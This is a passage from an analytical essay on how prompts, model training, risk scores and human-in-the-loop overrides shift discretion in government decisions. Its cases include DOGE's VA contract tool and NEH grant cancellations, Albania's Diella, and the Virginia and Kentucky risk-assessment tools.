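Chinook, one of the best-known tools of this kind, is also missing from the register, at least by name. Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a program based on Excel, since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on the summary without reading the full application. The department says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. That may be accurate, but if an officer reads only the summary, whoever chose its contents has decided which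 facts in the application the officer will consider.

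## How much power lies in writing the prompt and training the model?

An agency that uses a language model to decide cases can skip much of the work that Bovens and Zouridis described. The system designers they wrote about had to give each vague legal term an exact meaning before a computer could apply it. With a language model, someone writes a prompt in ordinary English and can leave the terms as vague as they were in the statute. The model still produces an answer in every case, and those answers in effect settle what the terms mean. The answers depend partly on whoever wrote the prompt and partly on the company that trained the model.

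### What goes into an answer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, during which the model acquires information about the law and associations for words such as "essential" or "disabled". The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and favour some kinds of answer over others. Some developers publish the principles they use at this stage, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

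The model is trained and its standing instructions (often called a system prompt) are written before any case arrives. For each case, the agency sends the model one long text containing those instructions, the case file and a question. The model continues the text, and that continuation is its decision.

| Layer | What it settles | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What words tend to mean to the model and which answers it favours | The developer |
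| Choice of model | Whose training the agency relies on, and which version | Purchasing officials |
| Standing instructions | The test each case must meet, and what happens when the file is unclear | Agency staff or a vendor |
| Case file | The facts the model receives | Applicants, front-line officials, and whoever decides how much of the file to send |
| Form of answer | Whether the model may answer "unclear", and whether its reasons come before or after its answer | Whoever writes the prompt |

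The answer format set in the prompt can change how useful a model's explanation is. A model writes in order, so if the prompt puts "yes" or "no" before the reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the answer and are a justification added afterward. Many newer models work through a problem before they answer, which reduces this difficulty.

Someone also has to decide how to present the dispute. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models acting as judges, used a template that summarized the legal issue and then gave the arguments for each party in turn. In a court that worked this way, whoever wrote the summary would have some influence over the result before either party argued.

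### One word, thousands of cases

A small change of wording can alter many decisions because the agency sends the same prompt with every case. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to each of 50,000 benefit claims, and always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. An official changes "serious difficulty" to "real difficulty" in the standing instructions, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5 for each claim. A claim that had a 40% probability of "yes" had odds of 2 to 3, and now has odds of 1 to 1. If 3,000 claims were between 40% and 50%, all of them change from refusals to approvals.

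In this example, the new word has the same effect as a lower threshold. Real rewordings are less predictable because they can raise the odds in one case and lower them in another. An official can use the existing scores to count the cases affected by a new threshold, but has to run the cases again to count those affected by a new word.

The developer's later training can have a similar effect. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked several models a plain question about 138 insurance claims, before and after the developers had trained them to follow instructions. The policies, claims and question stayed the same, but Google's Gemma model classified 39 of the claims as covered before this training and 131 after it, while one of Meta's Llama models went from 80 to none. These were small models, unsuitable for an agency to use for this job, so the size of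 the changes is weak evidence about current systems.

An agency that rents a model over the internet faces the same risk whenever the developer updates it. Developers often let customers stay on one version for a while but eventually retire it. Unless the agency keeps a set of old cases and runs them through each new version, its staff may not notice that the model now applies the same instruction differently.

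### Does the wording change the answer?

American judges have tried asking models what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline, and later asked about "physically restrained" in a robbery case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that such a query assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it.

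The law professor Jonathan Choi tested the second assumption in 2025. Choi took five questions about the meaning of contracts from an article that recommended using language models for such questions, and generated 2,000 rewordings of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the answers varied considerably with the wording, across different models, training methods and ways of extracting the answer.

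Five questions are a small sample, so Purushothama and colleagues used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. They put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, keeping the facts and the policy the same. One wording asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed this to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or that the person was not covered, and two offered lettered options. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine wordings.

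That figure makes the models look more erratic than they would be in ordinary use, because some of the wordings are confusing even for people, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered?" Models departed from their own majority answer in about 9% of combinations when asked the plain yes-or-no question, but in about 61% when asked whether they disagreed that the person was covered. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, however, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

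Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey in which about 30 people had judged each scenario. With the best prompt wording, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, against 61% for always answering "covered". One odd error involved an artist who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint ruined the walls below. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her.

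When a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt, anyone who can try several prompts and show only one gains power. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". A judge who already leans towards the insurer could reword the question until the model agrees, then cite the answer as independent evidence. The judge would have as much discretion as before, but readers of the judgment would find it harder to see. Newsom published the questions, which lets readers try other wordings.

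Even an identical prompt sometimes produced different answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled 500 hard questions from real cases and asked leading models of the time which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word, to zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes favored different parties when asked the same question again. Nobody had chosen the result in those cases, so it would be misleading to say that the prompt writer or the developer had gained the power to decide them.

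### When models agree with one another

A stable model can still differ from the officials it replaces. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in an international war crimes case, with four versions that vary whether the file portrays the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The human judges had shown the opposite pattern.

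Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges by changing the prompt, but failed. This suggests that training can limit what a prompt writer can do. An agency that wanted its model to consider hardship might add that to the instructions and find that results barely changed. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one imaginary case and one model that newer ones have long surpassed, and the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, with about eight for each.

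It is unclear how much sensitivity to wording has shrunk in the models of 2026. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang found that the stability of verdicts from models that grade other models' answers "remains largely unexamined", so they built a benchmark of reworded prompts to test it. Their tasks cover qualities such as factual accuracy and coherence, so a good score would not show how a model handles a statute.

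The closest legal evidence from 2026, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, compares models rather than prompt wordings. Three examiners trained by the Thai bar council and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. All 29 graders agreed closely where the marking rules spelled out what to do. Where the rules didn't cover the point, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, for instance over how heavily to penalise an answer that lacked the decisive citation. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority reading.

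With human examiners, a candidate's mark depended partly on who read the paper, the kind of inequality Frankel complained about. Almost any of these models would remove that inequality by applying the majority reading to everyone. But the rules did not establish that the majority was right, and no official decided that it was. According to the study, anyone who selects a model for its agreement with a panel of people will build in the majority's reading. A purchasing official could therefore settle an open legal question for every future case while believing that the choice was about quality.

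### Contracts for veterans' hospitals

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals, counted 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, enlisted Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, to help with the review. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Lavingia had founded a small e-commerce company but had no experience in health care or government and no formal training in AI. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to write some of the code.

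The tool labelled a contract "munchable" if the department could do without it. The prompt's decisive test was whether the contract was "directly supporting patient care". The model also had to flag work that the department's own staff could easily do, and contracts connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, which the prompt did not define. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

ProPublica's analysis of the prompts shows that much depended on choices that had little to do with policy. The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said this was because he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract, so an earlier purchasing decision helped determine how much of each document the model received. The model also misread amounts of money, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when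 some were worth as little as $35,000.

The prompt also affected how the model treated missing information. For one contract, the model recorded every field as "not found" but still labelled the contract munchable because nothing showed that it involved essential medical care. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. This default counted missing evidence against the contractor, much as Robodebt used averages when people did not supply payslips. The prompt writer could instead have told the model to leave unclear contracts alone.

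Later changes to the prompt pushed the model toward flagging more contracts. Lavingia said that one section probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification made in response to a past error dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Such changes have much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a contract, but they leave no number for an outsider to compare.

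The flags were not final. Lavingia said he passed the list to department employees, that no contract ended without human review, and that he would never advise anyone to run the code and follow its output. The department also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts from the list among the nearly 600 cancellations the department had announced. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those would have survived without the tool, and many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

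Lavingia published the code and the prompt in late March 2025, with Musk's permission. Contractors then wrote to ask how to avoid losing their contracts or why they had lost them. Their questions were reasonable, but they also show how people can learn what to write from a published prompt. A contractor who puts the words "direct patient care" on the first page may do better than one who does the same work but describes it on page 40.

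### Grants for the humanities

DOGE staff had far more control over the result at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research, museum exhibitions and documentaries. In April 2025, the agency ended more than 1,400 grants. Two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which ones. Both held posts at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) noted that both men admitted not understanding their own ChatGPT-based method.

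Fox wrote the prompt. According to the exhibits on *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a page by the American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued, he submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and then explain it, using less than 120 characters in total.

The words "at all" in the prompt meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough for a "yes". A whaling museum applied for money to design an exhibit for a new pavilion housing a full-size whale skeleton, and promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. ChatGPT linked this to DEI principles. It also answered "yes" for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust and for an anthology of stories by Soviet Jewish writers. A prompt that asked whether a project's main purpose was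 to promote DEI would probably have spared the whaling exhibit. The 120-character limit left little room to explain that a connection was slight, and the explanation came after the answer.

The court found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed these explanations. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He testified that the documentary about slave labour was indeed related to DEI.

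The law put Michael McDonald, the acting chair, in charge of the grants. He recommended keeping some of them, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald told them by email that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding the projects on the list. Fox drafted the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name. McDonald later testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

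The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge rejected this in May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the answers. The court held that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants and that ending them violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

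The case is clear evidence that power shifted from the acting chair to DOGE, but weaker evidence that the prompt caused the shift. Fox had begun searching the grants for keywords such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" before meeting the agency's leaders. DOGE also used ratings that NEH staff had already made of how much each grant promoted DEI. The agency ended more grants than the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers covered, so those answers cannot account for all the cancellations. Another criterion was that a grant dated from the Biden administration. With political backing and a chair who felt unable to refuse, the two men could probably have cancelled the grants using the keyword list alone. ChatGPT let them quickly produce a written reason for each grant, in language that looked like an assessment.

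### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella. He presented it as a way to stop corruptible officials from deciding who wins public contracts. If this worked as promised, discretion would move from the officials who judge bids to the people who write Diella's instructions and maintain the system.

Those people worked for AKSHI, the state agency for information technology, which prosecutors were soon investigating. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, also examined the agency's role. Albanian summaries of the network's work, in Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* and 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, describe a major investigation into rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. By November 2026, a former head of the state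 intelligence service faced charges of corruption and money laundering in the case, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026).

These allegations concern people and tenders, and do not show that anyone used Diella to steer a contract. Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. Even if that claim is wrong, the government's plan leaves room for corruption. Although a model cannot take a bribe, an official who controls its instructions can, and that official could favour a bidder in every tender by adding one requirement to the prompt.

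Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, largely because it had no jurisdiction over the dispute. It also declared that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Albanian officials therefore remain legally responsible for whatever Diella does. The American court took the same view of ChatGPT, but it could use emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to work out which officials had made the decisions.

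Procurement law is also hard to apply. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how three models did on the exam for membership of the Polish board that hears procurement appeals. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%, and their written judgments contained what the human judges called "cardinal errors". The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. One judge said of the written work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", a criticism that applies to any model that writes better than it applies the law.

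### Buying a neutral model

Agencies can write their own prompts, but very few could train a competitive model, so they depend on a handful of companies to do it. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests inherently shape these models. A developer may train a model to avoid controversy or protect the company's reputation, and those choices can affect how the model interprets a statute that nobody at the company had in mind.

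The US government has tried to influence how models are trained and prompted as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The order names DEI as an example of an ideology that developers must not build in. The White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts in December 2025.

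A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or evaluation results, and does not normally have to hand over the model itself. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. That gives developers a reason to anticipate what officials will object to. A developer that sells one model to everybody might change it for everyone to keep its federal customers, though it could also sell the government a separate version.

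The rules therefore give some of the developer's power to the officials who decide what counts as neutral. Neutrality is hard to define. In the Thai study, nearly all the models favoured one of two coherent readings of a rule that was silent on the point, and an official could call that preference bias or common sense. A judgment about neutrality also reaches further than most government decisions, because one model may serve many agencies. An official who persuades a developer to change how its model treats a disputed subject could affect grants, benefits and visas at once, without writing a prompt for any of them.

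The order stops developers from deliberately building ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user's prompt asks for them or the user can readily see them. Fox's question about DEI would fall under the first exception, because Fox, not the developer, supplied the test. An agency could therefore buy a model that met both principles and still use it to sort grants by viewpoint.

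## Do officials who keep an override keep the power?

Agencies often answer worries about prompts, data and thresholds by pointing out that a person, known as a human in the loop, still makes the final decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds this safeguard in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in recent state legislation. But an official can have an override and be unable in practice to use it. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities had the legal power to keep any grant, but gave way when DOGE's staff refused.

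One way to test whether officials keep the power is to change a system's output while keeping the case the same. If their decisions change, whoever controls the output holds some of the power; otherwise, the officials have kept it. The test can mislead when the output is informative, because an official who learns something from a score and acts on it has not lost any power. The most useful studies therefore look at changes that reveal little or nothing new about the person being assessed.

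### Virginia's tick box

Virginia's judges could reject the advice of the state's risk tool for drug, larceny and fraud offenders. If an offender scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but also departed from its advice in systematic ways.

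An offender just below the cut-off is hardly less dangerous than one just above it, so a jump in sentences at that point must come from the tool's recommendation. In a longer working version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. The people who set the cut-off therefore had real influence. Yet fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative received one, and that was still roughly true in the 2025 fiscal year.

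The tool did not reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 percentage points. A judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to steal again and still think he deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old. On this point judges largely kept control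 of the purpose of a sentence, though this somewhat undermined the tool's stated purpose. The 2024 version estimates that following every recommendation would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores than white defendants, and judges were more forgiving of a high score when the defendant was white.

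Stevenson and Doleac write "judges" for brevity but acknowledge that prosecutors share the decision. Most Virginia felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often with an agreed sentence. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the risk worksheet, and the lawyers can know the result while they negotiate. Prosecutors therefore had some of the freedom to ignore the tool, and according to the hydraulic thesis, they had already gained power from sentencing reform.

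A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300%, but average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, because they could point to it if the offender committed another crime.

### Sharing the blame in Kentucky

Kentucky offers a cleaner test of that idea. Judges there set bail by telephone, usually in a few minutes, after a court employee describes the case. In early 2011 the employee could already tell the judge whether a 12-question checklist rated the person low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June a new state law recommended that judges not require money for release from anyone rated low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

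The checklist had not changed, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Decisions to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail rose by about 50%. Part of that increase may have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level before the law required them to hear it. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40% rise among defendants near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Even obviously low-risk defendants, who were accused of minor offences and scored zero, became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

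Albright's explanation is blame. A judge looks foolish if someone she released commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a person she kept in jail would have behaved. With the recommendation, as Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature. In a simplified form of Albright's model, the judge does not ask for money when:

**chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct < chance of detention × cost of detention**

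Suppose half the people asked for money cannot pay and stay in jail, and the judge gives each detention a weight of 2, so the right-hand side is 1. If misconduct would bring her blame of 5, she releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 20%. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 4, her limit rises to 25%. The legislature has changed her threshold, even though she still makes every decision and has the same information as before.

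The legislature had tried to make judges much more lenient. Under its cut-off of 14 points, about 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, while judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

According to *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have released all of them. This effect looks much smaller than Albright's partly because the brief measures releases and Albright measures bail decisions. Many defendants can post the money required, so a change in bail decisions need not change who is in jail. The Intercept (2020) reported that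 the effect had largely disappeared by 2016, and that judges faced no oversight or penalty for ignoring the scores.

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk avoided money bail at similar rates. Albright (2024), in an earlier draft, found that the law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Stevenson, quoted in The Intercept, interpreted similar findings from 2019 as showing that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Albright's later analysis favours a different explanation, that judges who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less. The racial gap shrank by three-quarters, and was no longer statistically significant, once the analysis allowed for differences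 in how each judge responded to the law.

Fear of blame cannot explain every override. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that bail judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The judges rejected most recommendations to detain, even though releasing someone against advice should be the greatest risk a judge can take with her reputation.

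### Officials who take no notice

In some places the advice has barely changed officials' decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, and argued that individual judges' distrust did not explain this. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that San Francisco uses, and found that showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions. In a 2026 review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them.

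The best recent field experiment comes from university admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) studied a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. Hansol Lee and colleagues had built two models that were about equally accurate but scored more than 70% of applicants differently. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants shown with the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two scores differed substantially.

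That is strong evidence that the officers kept the power to decide, at least when scores differed arbitrarily between models. They had essays, recommendation letters and school records to read, and the university attached no consequence to any score. The experiment does not show how they would have decided without a score, because everyone saw one. It also does not show how they would have decided if the screen had shown "reject" instead of "3". In Kentucky, judges who already had the risk level changed their decisions when the state told them what to do with it.

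All of these studies tested advice given as numbers or simple recommendations. A language model can also write a fluent argument for its answer, which may make the answer harder for an official to ignore.

### Catching a wrong score

An official who ignores a tool keeps the power but does nothing to correct the tool's mistakes. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool and overrode some of its mistakes. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when system errors had caused the wrong score to be displayed, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the screeners drew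 on experience and outside information, and investigated some families that the score would have left out.

Cheng and colleagues later found that screeners in the same county also reduced a racial gap. Black and white children's rates of investigation would have differed by 20% if the algorithm had decided alone, but they differed by 9% under the screeners' decisions. In Kentucky, discretion had widened a racial gap, so neither result supports a general rule about whether an override makes decisions fairer.

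The bail judges in the NBER summary overrode their algorithm less successfully. They too had information it lacked, such as details of the charges and of the defendant's mental health, but 90% of them did worse than the algorithm. They were trying to out-predict a tool that was working as designed, whereas the Allegheny screeners were spotting scores that were wrong by the tool's own standard, which a caller's account might easily reveal. Overrides may therefore be useful for correcting scores based on faulty inputs, but not for improving ordinary forecasts.

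### Green's objection

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, and some require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them share two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies still make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because people can say that a human is checking.

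The weakest policies, such as a ban on fully automated decisions, are the easiest to satisfy, because an official who clicks "accept" 200 times a day has complied. Requiring meaningful involvement is better, but an agency can write that requirement into a manual without checking whether officials notice errors. Experiments give reason to doubt that they will. Lee and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which is when intervention matters most.

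The Allegheny screeners are a counterexample to any claim that oversight always fails, but they fit Green's practical proposal quite well. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that its own form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. Allegheny could have offered some evidence, though most agencies with a human in the loop probably could not.

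Green also warns that oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility, because the official who failed to catch the error takes the blame. Albright found something like the reverse, with judges passing blame up to the legislature. Both can happen in the same system, since an official who follows the advice can say that the state recommended it, and the agency can reply that the official was free to refuse. Nobody may then accept responsibility for the decision to the person it harmed.

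### What it costs to disagree

Whether an official uses an override depends a good deal on how much trouble it causes, most obviously how much time it takes. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers work to tight schedules with many cases to review (University of Michigan Ford School, February 2025).

A hypothetical caseworker has 40 claims to finish in an eight-hour day. Accepting the system's result takes 10 minutes per claim, so accepting all 40 takes 400 minutes and leaves her 80. If an override takes an extra 40 minutes of checking and paperwork, she has time for two. On a day when six results look wrong to her, she has to accept four of them. Her manager could double the number of overrides she has time for by cutting her caseload to 30, or reduce that number to zero by raising her caseload to 48, without changing the software or her legal powers.

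Whether officials follow a recommendation depends on how much longer it takes to disagree than to agree, not just on how quickly they decide. Kentucky's judges spent only minutes on each case but still overruled most of the recommendations, because they could do so by saying two words on the telephone.

A duty to give reasons also makes an override harder to use, and Virginia's sentencing rules allow a rough comparison of decisions with and without that duty. A judge who sentences outside the state's voluntary guidelines must justify it in writing. But when the risk tool recommended an alternative to prison, a judge could impose the ordinary prison term without explanation, because both sentences counted as complying with the guidelines. Judges complied with the guidelines in about 80% of cases but followed fewer than half of the tool's recommendations. The duty to give reasons may not explain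 the whole difference, since the guideline ranges may have been closer to what judges wanted to do.

An agency can go further and count departures against the official. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and in 2009 compliance with the guidelines formally became part of that evaluation. Compliance had been around 80% since 2000 and stayed there, so the new rule had no obvious effect, although judges may have long suspected that legislators were paying attention to their compliance. Stevenson and Doleac still doubt that a risk tool can bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. Such a penalty would also make it harder for judges to correct the tool's errors.

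The power to override matters little if the official has no grounds to disagree with the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that no database records, though her own tiredness or the defendant's manner may also sway her. Some of what a tool misses is easy to learn from someone who knows the defendants. Kentucky's checklist added points for defendants without a settled local address, on the assumption that they miss court. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that its homeless clients did return to court because the charity helped them. A judge who heard that from a lawyer had a good reason to override the checklist. A Canadian visa officer who reads only a software-made summary of the file may never come across such a reason.

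When open disagreement is difficult, officials may disagree in private. Brayne and Christin found that police and court professionals resisted algorithmic tools, and that where the tools took hold, discretion tended to move somewhere less visible and less accountable. An official who would need a supervisor's signature to reject a score can sometimes get the same result by answering one of the tool's questions differently. A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it may mean that officials agree with the system, have no time to contest its scores, or have learned which answers produce the result they want.

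### How far the parallel with sentencing guidelines holds

Sentencing guidelines have been both binding and advisory. A binding guideline resembles the Australian aged-care tool after the government removed the assessors' override, and an advisory one resembles the tools in Virginia and Kentucky. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that came close to an ideal test of advisory guidelines. It looked at cases where the recommended sentence was too high or too low because someone had miscalculated it. These errors gave judges no accurate information about the crime, but they still changed the sentences. Whoever writes advisory guidelines therefore has some power over judges, though less than if the guidelines were binding. The same is true of the federal guidelines since *Booker*.

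The parallel is weaker in the kind of information officials receive. A guideline recommends the sentence its drafters think is right. A risk score is a forecast, and a judge can believe it but reject the recommended action, as Virginia's judges did with young offenders. But a caseworker whose screen lists a claimant's income as too high can override the result only by showing that the figure is wrong, because the law requires a refusal if it is correct.

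Federal judges are also unusually well protected. They serve for life, explain their sentences in open court, and answer to appeal judges who did not write the guidelines. A caseworker answers to the agency that chose the software. The agency also sets her caseload and decides what she must write when she disagrees with the software, so it can make an advisory system nearly binding by lengthening the override form.

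## Is the power worse placed after it moves, and what can check it?

When a caseworker has no time to contest the software, the people who configured it in effect decide her cases. That could be an improvement. Frankel objected that hundreds of judges each held a power nobody had defined, and one rule from one office would have answered much of that complaint. Critics of automation reply that the people who now hold the power are harder to find and stop.

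### The case for a single rule

An agency can test a single rule in ways it could never test a thousand officials. If it suspects that its software treats carers unfairly, it can rerun 10,000 old files with only the entry for caring duties changed and count how many results differ. Partridge and Eldridge needed fifty judges to cooperate in order to run a similar test. If the results look indefensible, the agency can correct one line, and every later claimant benefits. Members of parliament can also question the minister who approved the rule. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) accepts that discretion tends to concentrate among a few designers and analysts, but argues that governments can specify and buy AI systems in ways that keep officials and legislators responsible.

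These advantages depend on somebody at the agency knowing what the rule is. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020), drawing on Citron's earlier research, reports that Colorado's benefits system used more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. Some were illegal. The system ended public health insurance for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no statute authorised, and it required staff to ask applicants whether they were "beggars". Programmers who put wrong rules into benefits systems mostly did so by mistake or through inattention.

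In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and the people who built and sold it could not or would not explain it. Calo and Citron argue that this threatens the reason for having agencies at all. Legislatures delegate power to agencies because they have expertise and can respond flexibly, and an agency that cannot explain its own system has shown neither.

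The Arkansas case also supports the other side. The claimants' lawyers found the errors, and a court stopped the state from using the system. If a hundred nurses had each underestimated amputees' needs in private, no single lawsuit could have corrected them all. Calo and Citron would still have agencies adopt technology, but only where it adds to their expertise or responsiveness, for instance by letting them model a policy before they introduce it.

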